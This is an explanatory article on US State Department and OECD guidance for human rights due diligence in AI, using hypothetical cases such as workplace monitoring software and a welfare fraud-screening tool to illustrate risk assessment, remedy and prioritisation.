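# US State Department and OECD guidance on human rights due diligence for AI

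## What the guidance is and where it came from

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which an organisation identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm to people's rights. Two government-backed guides apply it to artificial intelligence. The U.S. Department of State published the *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* ("the Profile") in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for economic policy and business, published the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* ("the OECD AI guidance") in 2026. Both guides are voluntary and take most of their vocabulary from older standards for business in general.

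A company might sell employers software that records what call-centre staff type, takes screenshots every few minutes and turns the results into a daily score. One customer might dismiss the staff with the lowest scores, and its managers might also learn from the screenshots who has been writing to a union organiser. What would the software company owe these workers, whom it does not employ, has no contract with and probably could not name?

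The case is invented, but governments have warned about the problem it illustrates. In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden warned against workplace AI that would "encourage undue worker surveillance." The State Department lists AI-enabled workplace monitoring among the harms that can follow when designers ignore foreseeable uses of a system.

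### The state's duty and the company's responsibility

The usual starting point is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuse by businesses, and companies should respect human rights by making sure their products and services do not infringe them. The principles also cover remedies for past harm.

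For the call-centre workers, the state's duty might mean a law on workplace surveillance, an inspector who enforces it and a tribunal that hears the dismissed employee. The U.S. Government's *National Action Plan on Responsible Business Conduct* (2024), a policy statement for American firms operating and investing abroad, describes how the federal government carries out this duty by regulating business activity, strengthening due diligence and helping people reach remedies. One of its examples is the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of December 2021, a binding law that bars imports made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region unless the customs commissioner finds clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour went into them.

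No such statute establishes the software company's responsibility to respect rights. A vendor does not break the law merely by disregarding the Guiding Principles, although the same conduct may well break a privacy or employment law somewhere. In the 2024 plan, the US government nonetheless said it expected every business, whatever its size, sector or ownership, to carry out human rights due diligence and treat the international standards as a minimum. This includes a ten-person start-up, though it can use a simpler process than a multinational.

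### Due diligence, adverse impact and business relationship

The plan also gives a working definition of human rights due diligence, in line with the Guiding Principles, under which a business identifies, anticipates, prevents and mitigates adverse impacts on human rights, and accounts for how it addresses them. An adverse impact is a harm that has happened or might happen. The OECD uses the term more widely, to include harm to society and the environment as well as to people. The dismissals in the call centre are actual impacts, while the chance that the next customer will use the screenshots to look for union members is a potential one. Because the term covers both, the vendor cannot wait for a complaint before acting.

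Human rights due diligence concerns risks to other people, as the U.S. Government stresses in its plan. This differs from financial due diligence before a takeover, in which the buyer checks for risks to itself, such as hidden debts, pending lawsuits or a shrinking market. The two kinds of risk can overlap, since an angry workforce may sue. But the monitoring contract could be profitable, lawful and well insured, and so pass every commercial check, while several hundred employees lose their privacy.

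A business relationship connects the vendor to those employees. The term covers suppliers, customers, investors and other parties connected to a company's operations, products or services. Indirect relationships count, and the value chain includes both those who supply the company and those who receive what it sells. The employer who bought the software is therefore a business relationship, as is the contractor whose staff labelled thousands of screenshots to train the scoring model. In a note to the Profile, the U.S. Department of State says that companies should also consider the rights of such data workers.

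How much the vendor should do depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. If the vendor sold the workers' private messages to a data broker, it would cause the harm. If it built a feature that flags conversations about unions, it would contribute to any harm the employer did with the flags. If the employer used an ordinary time-tracking tool against union members, the vendor might only be directly linked to the harm.

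Even then, the US government asks the company to weigh its leverage over the customer (its ability to change what the customer does), how crucial the relationship is, how severe and likely the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's rights. For example, cutting off the employer overnight might destroy the records workers need to prove unpaid overtime. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025), the proceedings of a symposium, uses the same sorting in plainer terms, calling closeness to the harm "attribution" and the power to influence it "leverage".

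So the vendor has responsibilities to the workers, even though it has never dealt with them. It should find out how its product affects them and act on what it finds. The US plan adds that it should talk to those affected, report publicly at least once a year and give people a safe way to complain.

### The five documents

The main texts, and the order on which the Profile builds, appeared over half a century:

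- **1976:** Governments adopt the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises.
- **2011:** The UN Human Rights Council endorses the Guiding Principles, and governments add human rights to the OECD Guidelines.
- **26 January 2023:** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its AI Risk Management Framework.
- **8 June 2023:** Governments update the OECD Guidelines.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
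- **25 July 2024:** The State Department publishes the Profile.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **19 February 2026:** The OECD publishes its AI guidance.

The **UN Guiding Principles** apply to all states and businesses. They are not a treaty, and no UN body can penalise a company for ignoring them. Much of their influence comes from governments and other organisations building them into their own rules and expectations. This has worked unevenly, and in its 2024 plan the US government judged that access to remedy had seen the weakest implementation of the three parts.

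The **OECD Guidelines** are joint recommendations from governments to companies on "responsible business conduct", which covers human rights, the environment and corruption. AusNCP, the Australian government's office for the Guidelines, gives 29 June to 3 July 2026 as their fiftieth-anniversary week in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The 2023 update broadened the chapter on science and technology and added expectations of due diligence for technology. The United States adheres to the Guidelines through a wider OECD declaration on international investment, according to Chambers' *Business and Human Rights 2025* (2025), a legal guide. Companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but each adhering government must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints.

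The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)** comes from a federal standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It offers organisations that build or use AI a general method for handling risk, under four headings: Govern (set up policies and institutions), Map (understand the context and find risks), Measure (assess and monitor them) and Manage (prioritise and respond). The framework is voluntary for companies, but federal agencies had less choice for a time, because President Biden's 2023 executive order called for minimum practices, partly derived from the framework, for government AI that affects people's rights or safety.

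The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy produced the **Profile** for governments, companies and civil society groups around the world. The Department describes it as "non-exhaustive, non-binding guidance". NIST uses the word "profile" for an adaptation of its AI Risk Management Framework to a particular kind of risk, technology or activity. The State Department's profile appeared on 25 July 2024, the day before NIST released one for generative AI. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) mentioned both in January 2025.

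The **OECD AI guidance** addresses multinational enterprises anywhere in the AI value chain. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it is meant to help companies implement the OECD Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles, a set of recommendations to governments and others on trustworthy AI. In those principles, the OECD had already asked its digital policy committee to develop practical guidance. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the civil society network OECD Watch, counts banks, manufacturers, hospitals and universities among the AI users the guidance reaches. The guidance would therefore cover the employer in the call-centre case, as an AI user, as well as the vendor.

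### How the documents connect

The State Department began with NIST's method for finding, measuring and treating risks, and added human rights as a standard for judging harm. Human rights are an internationally recognised list of what people are entitled to, and the Department argues that this gives NIST's actions a basis that holds across borders. As evidence, it cites a UN General Assembly resolution, adopted by consensus in March 2024, which affirmed that human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system.

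The Department attached passages and procedures from the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines to numbered items in the NIST AI RMF. Under the Map function, for example, it quotes the OECD Guidelines on matching the depth of due diligence to the severity and likelihood of harm. The basic sequence of assessing impacts, acting on the findings and tracking the results comes from the Guiding Principles.

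The OECD, by contrast, kept its own six-step due diligence process as the structure and marked, at the start of each step, where related provisions appear in existing AI risk frameworks. It thinks a company that seriously follows those frameworks will already meet many of its expectations, but finds that they cover consultation with affected people and remediation less thoroughly.

The choice of starting point may depend on who does the work. An engineer at the monitoring company who already uses the NIST AI RMF can find human rights tasks under familiar headings in the Profile. A colleague who checks suppliers against the OECD Guidelines can find AI examples under the headings she knows in the OECD AI guidance. The guides are not interchangeable, however. The Profile gives governments guidance on their own AI, whereas the OECD wrote for enterprises. OECD Watch complains that the OECD failed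 to call out governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI.

### Executive Order 14110 and the origin of the Profile

The foreign policy section of President Biden's executive order is less direct about ordering the Profile than *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* suggests. Castro, writing while the State Department was still drafting the Profile, described the order as directing the Department to develop guidance on human rights risks from AI.

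In Section 11 of the White House order, the President gave the Secretary of State and the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) 365 days to publish an "AI in Global Development Playbook". They were to coordinate with NIST and adapt its framework to conditions outside the United States, including human rights conditions. He also asked for a global AI research agenda. The stated purpose was to promote "safe, responsible, and rights-affirming" AI abroad. The President did not request a human rights profile in Section 11, although in Section 4.1 he explicitly requested NIST's generative AI profile as a companion to the framework.

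The administration's later accounts are consistent with a looser connection. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), a 26 July progress report on the order, lists the Profile and says that the Department developed it in close coordination with NIST and USAID, the same partners the President had named for the Playbook. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published three months later, credits the Department and USAID with the Playbook and the research agenda but does not mention the Profile. The Department describes the Profile as complementing and building upon the order, and promised that USAID would follow with guidance for international development. The Profile most likely grew out of the same work as the Playbook, under the order's general aims.

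In 2020 the Department had already issued voluntary guidance to help US businesses keep foreign governments from misusing products with surveillance capabilities. The Profile refers makers of AI surveillance systems to that guidance.

The U.S. Department of State based the Profile's list of example harms, and the rights it emphasises, on what it calls multistakeholder consultations. Those rights are privacy, equal protection, freedom of expression, and freedom of peaceful assembly and association. The Department presents them as illustrations and says that AI can affect other rights too. It does not name the people it consulted or record where they disagreed, so it is hard to judge whose experience shaped the list.

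The Department wrote the guidance because it saw a gap between AI practitioners and human rights specialists. It argued that people who design and deploy AI are often unfamiliar with human rights, and that few had translated the concepts for them. It also argued that guidance on human rights due diligence for AI was underdeveloped, and that people drafting AI frameworks had made little use of what due diligence specialists had learned. With the monitoring software, for example, an engineer can measure how often the daily score is wrong, but that doesn't measure whether a perfectly accurate score frightens people away from union meetings. A human rights specialist who sees the danger may not know which design decision to change.

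Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, feared that the Department would dwell on misuse and overlook the drawbacks of not using AI. He pointed to satellite images that can help expose forced labour. The finished Profile partly addresses his concern. In it, the Department asks organisations to weigh benefits to human rights as well as harms, and gives detecting forced labour as an example of a benefit.

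According to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, to which the Profile was linked, on 20 January 2025 and replaced it three days later. The new order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required officials to identify actions taken "pursuant to" the old one that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. It is debatable whether the Profile counts as such an action, given what Section 11 of the old order asked for. The Department has since moved the Profile to an archive website. The NIST AI RMF, which predates both orders, remains the main voluntary framework in the United States.

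## How the State Department's profile adds human rights to AI risk management

The State Department's Profile contains a table of harms and a list of actions. The table links lapses at each stage of an AI system's life to the harm they can cause later. The actions are organized by NIST's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and most are labeled with the number of a subcategory in the NIST framework.

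A hypothetical benefits agency wants a tool to screen 100,000 claimants for fraud. The claimants fall into two groups, one of 90,000 and one of 10,000 whose members mostly filled in the form in a second language. In both groups, 2% of claimants are fraudulent, and the tool catches 90% of them. It also flags 5% of honest claimants in the larger group and 10% in the smaller one.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
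|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,620 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Honest claimants | 88,200 | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| Wrong flags | 4,410 | 980 | 5,390 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 73% | 84% | 75% |

Three flags in four are wrong, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The smaller group makes up 10% of claimants but bears 18% of the errors. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 94% accuracy, since the tool does not flag 92,610 honest people.

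### Harms at each stage of a system's life

The State Department's table begins with planning and design, where designers may ignore ways the system could fail or be used for other purposes. Some may build a system knowing that it will violate rights. For example, the benefits agency might buy its tool to detect fraud, and another department might later want to use it to track where claimants live.

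At the data stage, the lapses include collecting or selling data without people's knowledge, and training on records that are inaccurate or leave some groups out. The Department says one possible result is that people are denied welfare benefits. The agency's higher error rate for second-language applicants could easily start with training records that contain few of their forms.

While building and testing a model, developers may fail to check for biased results or design the system so that staff act on its answers without further review. If nobody can explain why the system flagged someone, the person harmed may not even learn that a machine was involved. Organisations add to the danger when they release the system with earlier lapses uncorrected or without rules on acceptable use. Once it is running, the main lapse is giving people no way to report errors and obtain a remedy, so the same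 unjust decisions recur.

This arrangement helps the agency trace a harm back to a point where someone could have prevented it. But the Department does not estimate how likely the harms are or rank them, so the table is more useful for raising questions than for setting priorities.

### Govern: policies and responsibilities

The *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the functions and subcategories of NIST's framework. Organisations may perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to set up Govern first and then move to Map. NIST also warns against treating the actions as a checklist.

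The State Department sometimes added a lot to NIST's text, as it did for Govern 4.1. NIST's wording concerns a "safety-first mindset" among the people who design and use AI. The Department added a public human rights policy, in which a government body explains how it will protect rights in its AI work, or a business commits to respecting them. For instance, the benefits agency might promise never to stop a payment because of a flag alone.

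The agency would also make human rights due diligence part of its ordinary risk procedures (Govern 1.4) and train staff to recognise harmful bias (Govern 2.2). Because it is buying the tool, it would need a policy on risks from outside vendors (Govern 6.1). A sensible policy would require the vendor to disclose error rates for each group before the agency signs a contract.

Govern 1.7 covers retiring a system safely, and the Department asks for a procedure for cases where complaints reveal unacceptable effects on rights. The agency should decide in advance what would make it switch the system off and who can give the order. Officials who have just spent a year installing a system are badly placed to make these decisions once complaints arrive.

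### Map: consultation, net benefit and alternatives

NIST's Map 1.2 mainly calls for a team of people from different disciplines and backgrounds to help establish the context in which a system will operate. The State Department extended this to regular consultation, starting before design, with end users, civil society and communities the system could affect. For example, if an agency uses a tool to detect fraud, claimants from a smaller group might explain that several of their families often share one address, which the tool treats as a sign of fraud. The agency could learn this in an afternoon meeting, whereas error statistics would show only that something was wrong.

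The agency next has to define a specific and finite purpose (Map 1.1 and 3.3). It then weighs the tool's potential benefits (Map 3.1) against its costs (Map 3.2), using figures where feasible. Even if the benefits are greater, the Department asks organisations to show that the AI system is better suited to the task, on balance, than alternatives with fewer human rights risks, and to include alternatives without AI in the comparison.

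The tool flags 7,190 claims and finds 1,800 frauds, while checking the same number of claims at random would find about 144. The tool still might not be better than a routine check of claims against payroll records, which could catch fewer frauds but accuse far fewer honest people. If the tool is worse, the Department wants the agency to record which safeguards would make it the better choice.

Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of harm from both intended and unintended uses. In this case, the magnitude depends on what happens after the system flags a claim. A phone call from a caseworker is a nuisance, but a stopped payment can cause someone to lose their home. The agency could therefore make it a system requirement (Map 1.6) that a payment cannot be suspended until a caseworker has reviewed the claim.

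### Measure: indicators and independent assessors

Under Measure 1.1, the State Department asks for indicators that capture errors and their effects on individuals and groups, which rules out relying on the vendor's 94% figure. The agency would count wrong flags separately for each group and test the tool for fairness and bias (Measure 2.11).

If the agency then retrained the tool until the smaller group's error rate also fell to 5%, the two groups would have equal error rates and 490 fewer people would be wrongly flagged. Yet 73% of all flags would still be wrong. A tool can therefore pass a fairness test while thousands of honest claimants remain under suspicion, so the agency needs to measure total harm as well as its distribution.

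For effects that are hard to count, the Department accepts qualitative assessment (Measure 3.2), such as interviews with people who stopped applying for benefits because they feared an investigation.

For Measure 1.3, the Department calls for regular assessment in consultation with affected people. The assessment should also involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. NIST makes consultation with affected communities depend on the organisation's risk tolerance, a condition the Department dropped. But because the assessors can be internal, the benefits agency could use its own audit office. This is better than letting the project team assess its own work, though the audit office may still share the agency's interest in declaring the tool a success.

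A real agency would also lack the neat figures in the example. It would learn that a flag was wrong only after an investigation or a successful appeal, and it would seldom examine the people the tool had cleared. To estimate the tool's error rates, it would have to investigate a random sample of claims, both flagged and unflagged. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the framework that explains its approach to risk, warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and that laboratory results may differ from results in actual use.

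### Manage: priorities and redress

The agency now decides what to do about the risks it has found. The State Department wants "salient" human rights risks, meaning the most significant ones, to be among the high priorities (Manage 1.3). Honest people losing their income would clearly qualify. The Department adds that the risks left after treatment should not include "undue" risks to human rights. It took a similar phrase from the 2024 UN resolution, which calls on states to stop using AI that poses undue risks to those rights. The Department does not define "undue".

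The agency should publicise incidents that can affect rights and tell the affected communities about them (Manage 4.3). It should also set up redress mechanisms and an office that people can turn to (Manage 4.1). In the example, that office would need the power to restart payments and pay arrears, because an office that could only forward complaints would not help someone facing eviction.

In Manage 4.1, the Department describes the office as a contact point for "users" whose rights have suffered. That wording doesn't quite fit this case, because the tool's users are caseworkers, not claimants. A vendor reading it narrowly could build a help line for its customers and overlook everyone the system assesses. In the next sentence, the Department more broadly asks states to ensure that individuals harmed by AI can reach courts and other remedies, which makes the narrow reading harder for the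 benefits agency to justify.

### Two ideas of risk

AI risk management and human rights due diligence, which the Department's profile combines, use "risk" slightly differently. NIST defines it as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. Human rights due diligence looks at harm to people. NIST includes such harm, along with damage to organisations and the environment, but a method that also counts gains can produce a different answer.

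The benefits agency could estimate both the tool's benefits and its harms in dollars. If each detected fraud saves $5,000, the 1,800 correct flags save $9 million. If each wrong flag costs an honest claimant one monthly payment of $800, the loss is about $4.3 million. The tool then has a net benefit of nearly $4.7 million, but 5,390 people have gone a month without money they were entitled to. The savings go to the treasury, so they don't reduce those people's losses.

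Risk tolerance raises a similar problem. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept in pursuit of its objectives, subject to law and other rules. This works well enough when a company is risking its own money, but here the agency would set the tolerance and the claimants would bear most of the risk.

NIST lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The agency might transfer the financial risk by making the vendor pay for any lawsuits, but that would not help a claimant who has no money for rent. Accepting the risk would be even worse for her. The OECD's process instead focuses on preventing, reducing and repairing harms to others.

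The contrast is limited, because NIST also says that development and deployment should stop safely when severe harms are occurring, until the organisation can manage the risks, and the OECD lets companies consider an AI system's benefits when choosing how to mitigate a harm. The danger is that an organisation uses NIST's flexibility to treat a serious violation as acceptable in exchange for other benefits. The Department's ban on undue residual risks seems meant to prevent this, but the Department doesn't define them, so the ban's effect depends heavily on who applies it.

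### Where the net-benefit test came from

The Department adapted its net-benefit test from *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), a 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB told agencies to support the expected benefit with measures of positive outcomes for their own missions, such as lower costs or shorter waiting times. This approach suits a public body that must justify its spending, but it makes fraud savings easier to count than a claimant's fear of losing her home.

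OMB backed the test with a rule that agencies should not use AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. For systems affecting rights or safety, agencies had to adopt this and other minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The State Department borrowed the instructions on metrics but left out the rule against use. OMB had also asked whether AI suited the task better than other strategies, and the Department strengthened this comparison by specifying strategies with fewer human rights risks.

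OMB has since rescinded and replaced the memorandum, so the Profile cites a source that no longer governs federal agencies. The test can still be useful, as long as the agency doesn't use a net benefit as a reason to ignore the people who are harmed.

### Limited resources

Under Manage 1.2, both NIST and the State Department let available resources affect the order in which an organisation treats its risks. The Department then quotes the OECD Guidelines, which set priorities by severity and likelihood alone. The Department does not explain what to do when the two rules conflict.

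They could conflict at the benefits agency. Rewriting its warning letters in plainer language would be cheap, while having caseworkers review all 7,190 flags would be expensive. If the agency had staff for only 3,000 reviews and chose the cases at random, more than 3,000 honest claimants would be left without a review. An agency that chose by cost might rewrite the letters first and report that it had dealt with a priority.

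The OECD also expects the extent of due diligence to be proportionate to an enterprise's resources and to the severity of the harm. The best way to reconcile the two rules is probably to rank harms by severity and likelihood first, then let resources determine how quickly and by what method the agency acts. For example, the agency could reduce the number of flags until its caseworkers can review them all. Manage 2.1 supports this reading, because the Department asks organisations to identify the resources they would need to reduce the harm and to consider them when comparing the system with alternatives.

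### Whether appeal amounts to remedy

The OECD lists related provisions from other frameworks. Under remedy, it includes provisions from the UN Guiding Principles, two EU laws and frameworks from Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom, but none from NIST. It lists NIST's Manage 4 under preventing harm and under communication. This seems to contradict the Profile, which places redress under Manage 4.1.

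The wording of the NIST framework explains most of the difference. NIST mentions "appeal and override" in Manage 4.1, as part of monitoring a system after deployment, and asks in Measure 3.3 for ways to report problems and appeal outcomes. An appeal can reverse a wrong flag, but remedy also aims to put the claimant in the position she would have been in without it, which may mean arrears, compensation for late-payment fees and an apology. The State Department added this stronger idea by writing "redress" next to NIST's subcategory number.

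The OECD cautions that its lists do not establish equivalence between frameworks, so the missing entry alone is weak evidence. But it is consistent with the gap on remedy that the OECD sees in such frameworks, which OECD Watch wanted the OECD to spell out. If the benefits agency follows the NIST framework without the Profile, it could have an appeals form but no plan for compensation.

### Criticism of the Profile

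Some critics found the Profile too weak. In *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, Wells (2024), a visiting fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute, argued that guidance without enforcement is "mere rhetoric". Wells reasoned that profit-driven companies may find human rights standards burdensome unless they face incentives or penalties. Wells also wanted more detail on finding and reducing bias, more diverse development teams, and systems that non-experts can audit.

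The State Department's Profile partly addresses bias. It covers unrepresentative data, staff training, diverse internal teams and fairness testing, but it sets no thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether error rates of 10% for one group and 5% for another are acceptable. Wells is right that a company can ignore the Profile without direct consequences, though the Department never claimed to enforce it. In a note, the Department quotes UN guidance that states should enforce laws requiring generative AI companies to respect human rights, which leaves the task to legislators.

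Before publication, Castro had raised the opposite concern, that caution would delay benefits of AI such as new medicines and cheaper health care. He argued that the harm from delay goes unnoticed unless someone analyses it. The Department does ask organisations to weigh benefits, but it asks them to justify an AI system against the alternatives. It does not ask an organisation that rejects AI to document the harm done by its existing methods.

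That omission could matter to the benefits agency. If its caseworkers wrongly accused 8,000 people a year without the tool, rejecting the tool would protect nobody. NIST recognises that a human baseline is needed when AI replaces or assists human work, but says it is difficult to establish. The agency should measure how often its caseworkers make this mistake now before deciding whether to use the tool.

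In a letter dated 19 September 2024, Senators Peter Welch and Richard Durbin called the Profile a "critical first step" (Office of Senator Welch, 2024). They urged the Department to consider how to apply it, and expand it where necessary, to evaluate possible human rights violations in armed conflict. The Profile already mentioned conflict settings under Map 5.1 as an example of a context with different risks. This gives an organisation a reason to investigate, but no method for assessing systems such as software that helps an army select targets.

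The treatment of data workers also deserves criticism, although Wells, Castro and the senators did not raise it. The State Department put the people who label training data in a footnote, and none of the harms in its table concerns their pay or working conditions. The Department does include labour rights among the subjects of impact assessments under Measure, but a hurried reader at the benefits agency could still read the whole table without wondering who labelled the old claims as honest or fraudulent, or under what conditions.

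### Evidence of use

There seems to be no published case of a company or public agency applying the Profile. NIST's website publicises it, but that doesn't show that anyone has used it. Some organisations may have used it privately, since they have no duty to report that they follow voluntary guidance. Without a documented case, nobody can say how much the actions cost to carry out, or whether they have ever led an organisation to change or abandon an AI system.

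## How a company carries out OECD due diligence on AI

In 2023, governments updated the OECD Guidelines and added to the technology chapter its first recommendation that companies look for harm their technology might do. Chapter IX of the OECD (2011) edition, "Science and Technology", was about spreading know-how. Its five recommendations included fitting in with the host country's technology plans, hiring local technical staff and working with local universities, but not due diligence. The closest the OECD came was a comment that firms selling or licensing technology "may want to consider" the technology's long-term environmental and other impacts.

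Chapter IX of the OECD (2023) text, renamed "Science, Technology and Innovation", keeps much of the old advice but now covers the "development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology", as well as the gathering and use of data. Because it covers financing, it applies to investors, including venture capital funds that develop no technology themselves. The chapter's first numbered recommendation is to carry out risk-based due diligence. Governments also became more cautious about technology transfer. In 2011 they wanted "rapid diffusion", but in 2023 they asked for voluntary, safe and secure transfer, and for licences with safeguards against adverse impacts.

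In its commentary on the update, the OECD (2023) also clarified that due diligence covers what business customers do with a product, including misuse the company could reasonably foresee. The OECD does not generally count individual consumers as business relationships, but a company can still contribute to harm they do. For example, if someone used an image generator to make sexual pictures of a colleague, the developer might have contributed by releasing the generator without filters.

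### Three groups of companies

The OECD sorts the companies it addresses in its AI guidance by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies inputs, such as labelled data, code, computing power, chips and money.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. It can include a firm that adapts someone else's model and releases the result.
- Group 3 uses AI in its own operations, products or services. A bank or a furniture maker can belong here.

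One company can belong to several groups. Most of the OECD's examples are for Group 2, but the other groups also have to address harm from their own activities. A furniture maker would weigh the risks of its AI against its other risks, and might reasonably decide to look first at the timber it buys.

In the OECD's usage, a company deploys a system by making it available, while under the EU AI Act a "deployer" is someone who uses one. An EU deployer is therefore closer to Group 3 than to Group 2.

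### The six steps

A hypothetical company makes software that decides whether entries in different databases refer to the same person. A power supplier uses it to merge customer accounts, and a police force uses it to check names against arrest warrants. The company belongs to Group 2 and the power supplier to Group 3. The police force is one of the company's business relationships even though it is not an enterprise, because the OECD's definition includes state bodies.

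The OECD sets out six steps, which the company might take as follows:

1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management. The company gives its board oversight of AI risks and bases part of its sales staff's bonuses on how well they check customers.
2. Identify and assess adverse impacts. It keeps a register of its AI systems and puts each new one through a short questionnaire, with a deeper investigation if the answers suggest high risk. It also flags high-risk sales, such as the one to the police, for review before anyone approves them.
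3. Cease, prevent and mitigate those impacts. It releases the software in stages and prohibits certain uses. It decides in advance who can suspend the system, and does so if severe harm is occurring.
4. Track the results. It monitors whether errors increase as the data change, and checks that customers have made the improvements they promised.
5. Communicate what it has done. It publishes the significant risks it has found and its criteria for ranking them, and gives affected people the information they need in a form they can understand.
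6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, where appropriate. For someone the police wrongly detained, this might mean compensation, medical care, an apology and a change to the software that prevents a repeat.

The steps run at the same time and inform one another. A complaint under step six may reveal a risk that the company missed under step two. The OECD does not expect every action to suit every company, and it describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not perfection. This is realistic, but it makes failure hard to establish, because a company with poor results can point to procedures that are better than last year's.

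### Cause, contribute or directly linked

Under step two, the company also has to work out how it is involved in each harm. The table sets out what should follow.

| Involvement | Action on the harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Stop or prevent it | Provide remedy or cooperate in it |
| Contributes to it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Remedy its contribution |
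| Is directly linked to it | Use leverage, and build more if necessary, to get the other party to prevent or reduce it | Press the other party to provide remedy; no duty to provide it itself, though it may help |

The simplest case is a company that causes harm itself. In the OECD's example, a developer trains a generative model on its subscribers' private data without properly informing them, then fails to stop the model from revealing those data in its answers. The developer causes this harm to privacy even if no other company does anything wrong.

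Contribution is harder to judge. It has to be substantial, meaning that the company's activities cause, help or encourage someone else to do harm in more than a minor way. In the OECD's scenario, Company X makes software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. It can flag fatigue, aggression and frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It buys the software for a warehouse and uses the results to help decide whom to dismiss as a suspected union organiser.

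The OECD concludes that Company X contributed to the harm because it designed a system whose intended use was likely to cause harm, did not include sufficient safeguards, and sold it to a customer whose record made abuse more likely. Company X therefore has to address its own part, for instance by removing the feature that flags criticism of the employer, and help provide a remedy for the dismissed workers, rather than leave all of this to Company A.

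In a variation, a university obtains the same software to study worker productivity, then also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and the university was not a foreseeably high-risk customer.

This reasoning is questionable because the software is the same in both cases, so the university's version lacks the safeguards too. The OECD seems to give great weight to the customer's stated use and whether the seller had reason to doubt it. A seller could exploit this by asking few questions and keeping the answers on file. The 2023 commentary partly prevents this because the seller must also consider misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. It is easy to foresee that an employer might be tempted to use monitoring software on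 its own staff.

The OECD does not say whether Company X is still directly linked to the university's misuse. It probably is, because an organisation that receives a product counts as a business relationship, and the university used the product to do the harm. Company X would then have no duty to compensate the employees, but it should still press the university to stop.

One OECD example shows how a company can be directly linked to harm through a supplier. Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys its training images from Company B, whose workers review and label thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many of the workers report harm to their mental health. Company B offers them no psychological support, has no system for hearing their concerns and operates where the law gives them little protection. Company Y neither caused nor contributed to this harm,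 but it is directly linked to it because it buys the images from Company B.

Company Y could ask for counselling and limits on exposure to graphic images, write them into the contract and offer further orders if Company B complies. It should also look at its own buying practices, because a very low price or a tight deadline might be why Company B gives its workers no breaks. If Company Y keeps buying and does nothing to reduce the risk, its linkage may turn into a contribution over time. The OECD sets no deadline, but a company that has known about the harm for a year and only sent one email would have a weak case for saying that it was still only linked.

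### Deciding which harm comes first

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once has to rank them by severity and likelihood. The OECD judges severity by three factors:

- Scale is the gravity of the harm. The OECD's examples include AI that helps determine the length of criminal sentences.
- Scope is the reach of the harm, for example the number of people affected. One example is a biased system that leads to the cancellation of welfare payments for thousands of families.
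- Irremediability is the extent to which nobody can restore people to the situation they were in before. Here the OECD gives the example of a chatbot that recommends self-harm.

Likelihood is an estimate of whether the harm will occur. Evidence about other products, such as repeated reports that people have misused similar systems, can inform this estimate.

Suppose the record-matching company finds two risks for the coming year. One is a 50% chance that the software will merge the wrong accounts at the power supplier and produce incorrect bills for 50,000 people. The other is a 5% chance that it will confuse names in the police database and lead to the wrongful detention of 20 people.

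| | Billing error | Wrongful detention |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually low | Very high |
| Scope | 50,000 people | 20 people |
| Irremediability | Low, since the supplier can refund the money | High, since nobody can give back the time |
| Likelihood | 50% | 5% |
| Expected number affected | 25,000 | 1 |

Multiplying the likelihood by the number of people gives the expected number affected. By that measure, the billing error is 25,000 times as large, but the measure gives an incorrect bill the same weight as a night in a cell.

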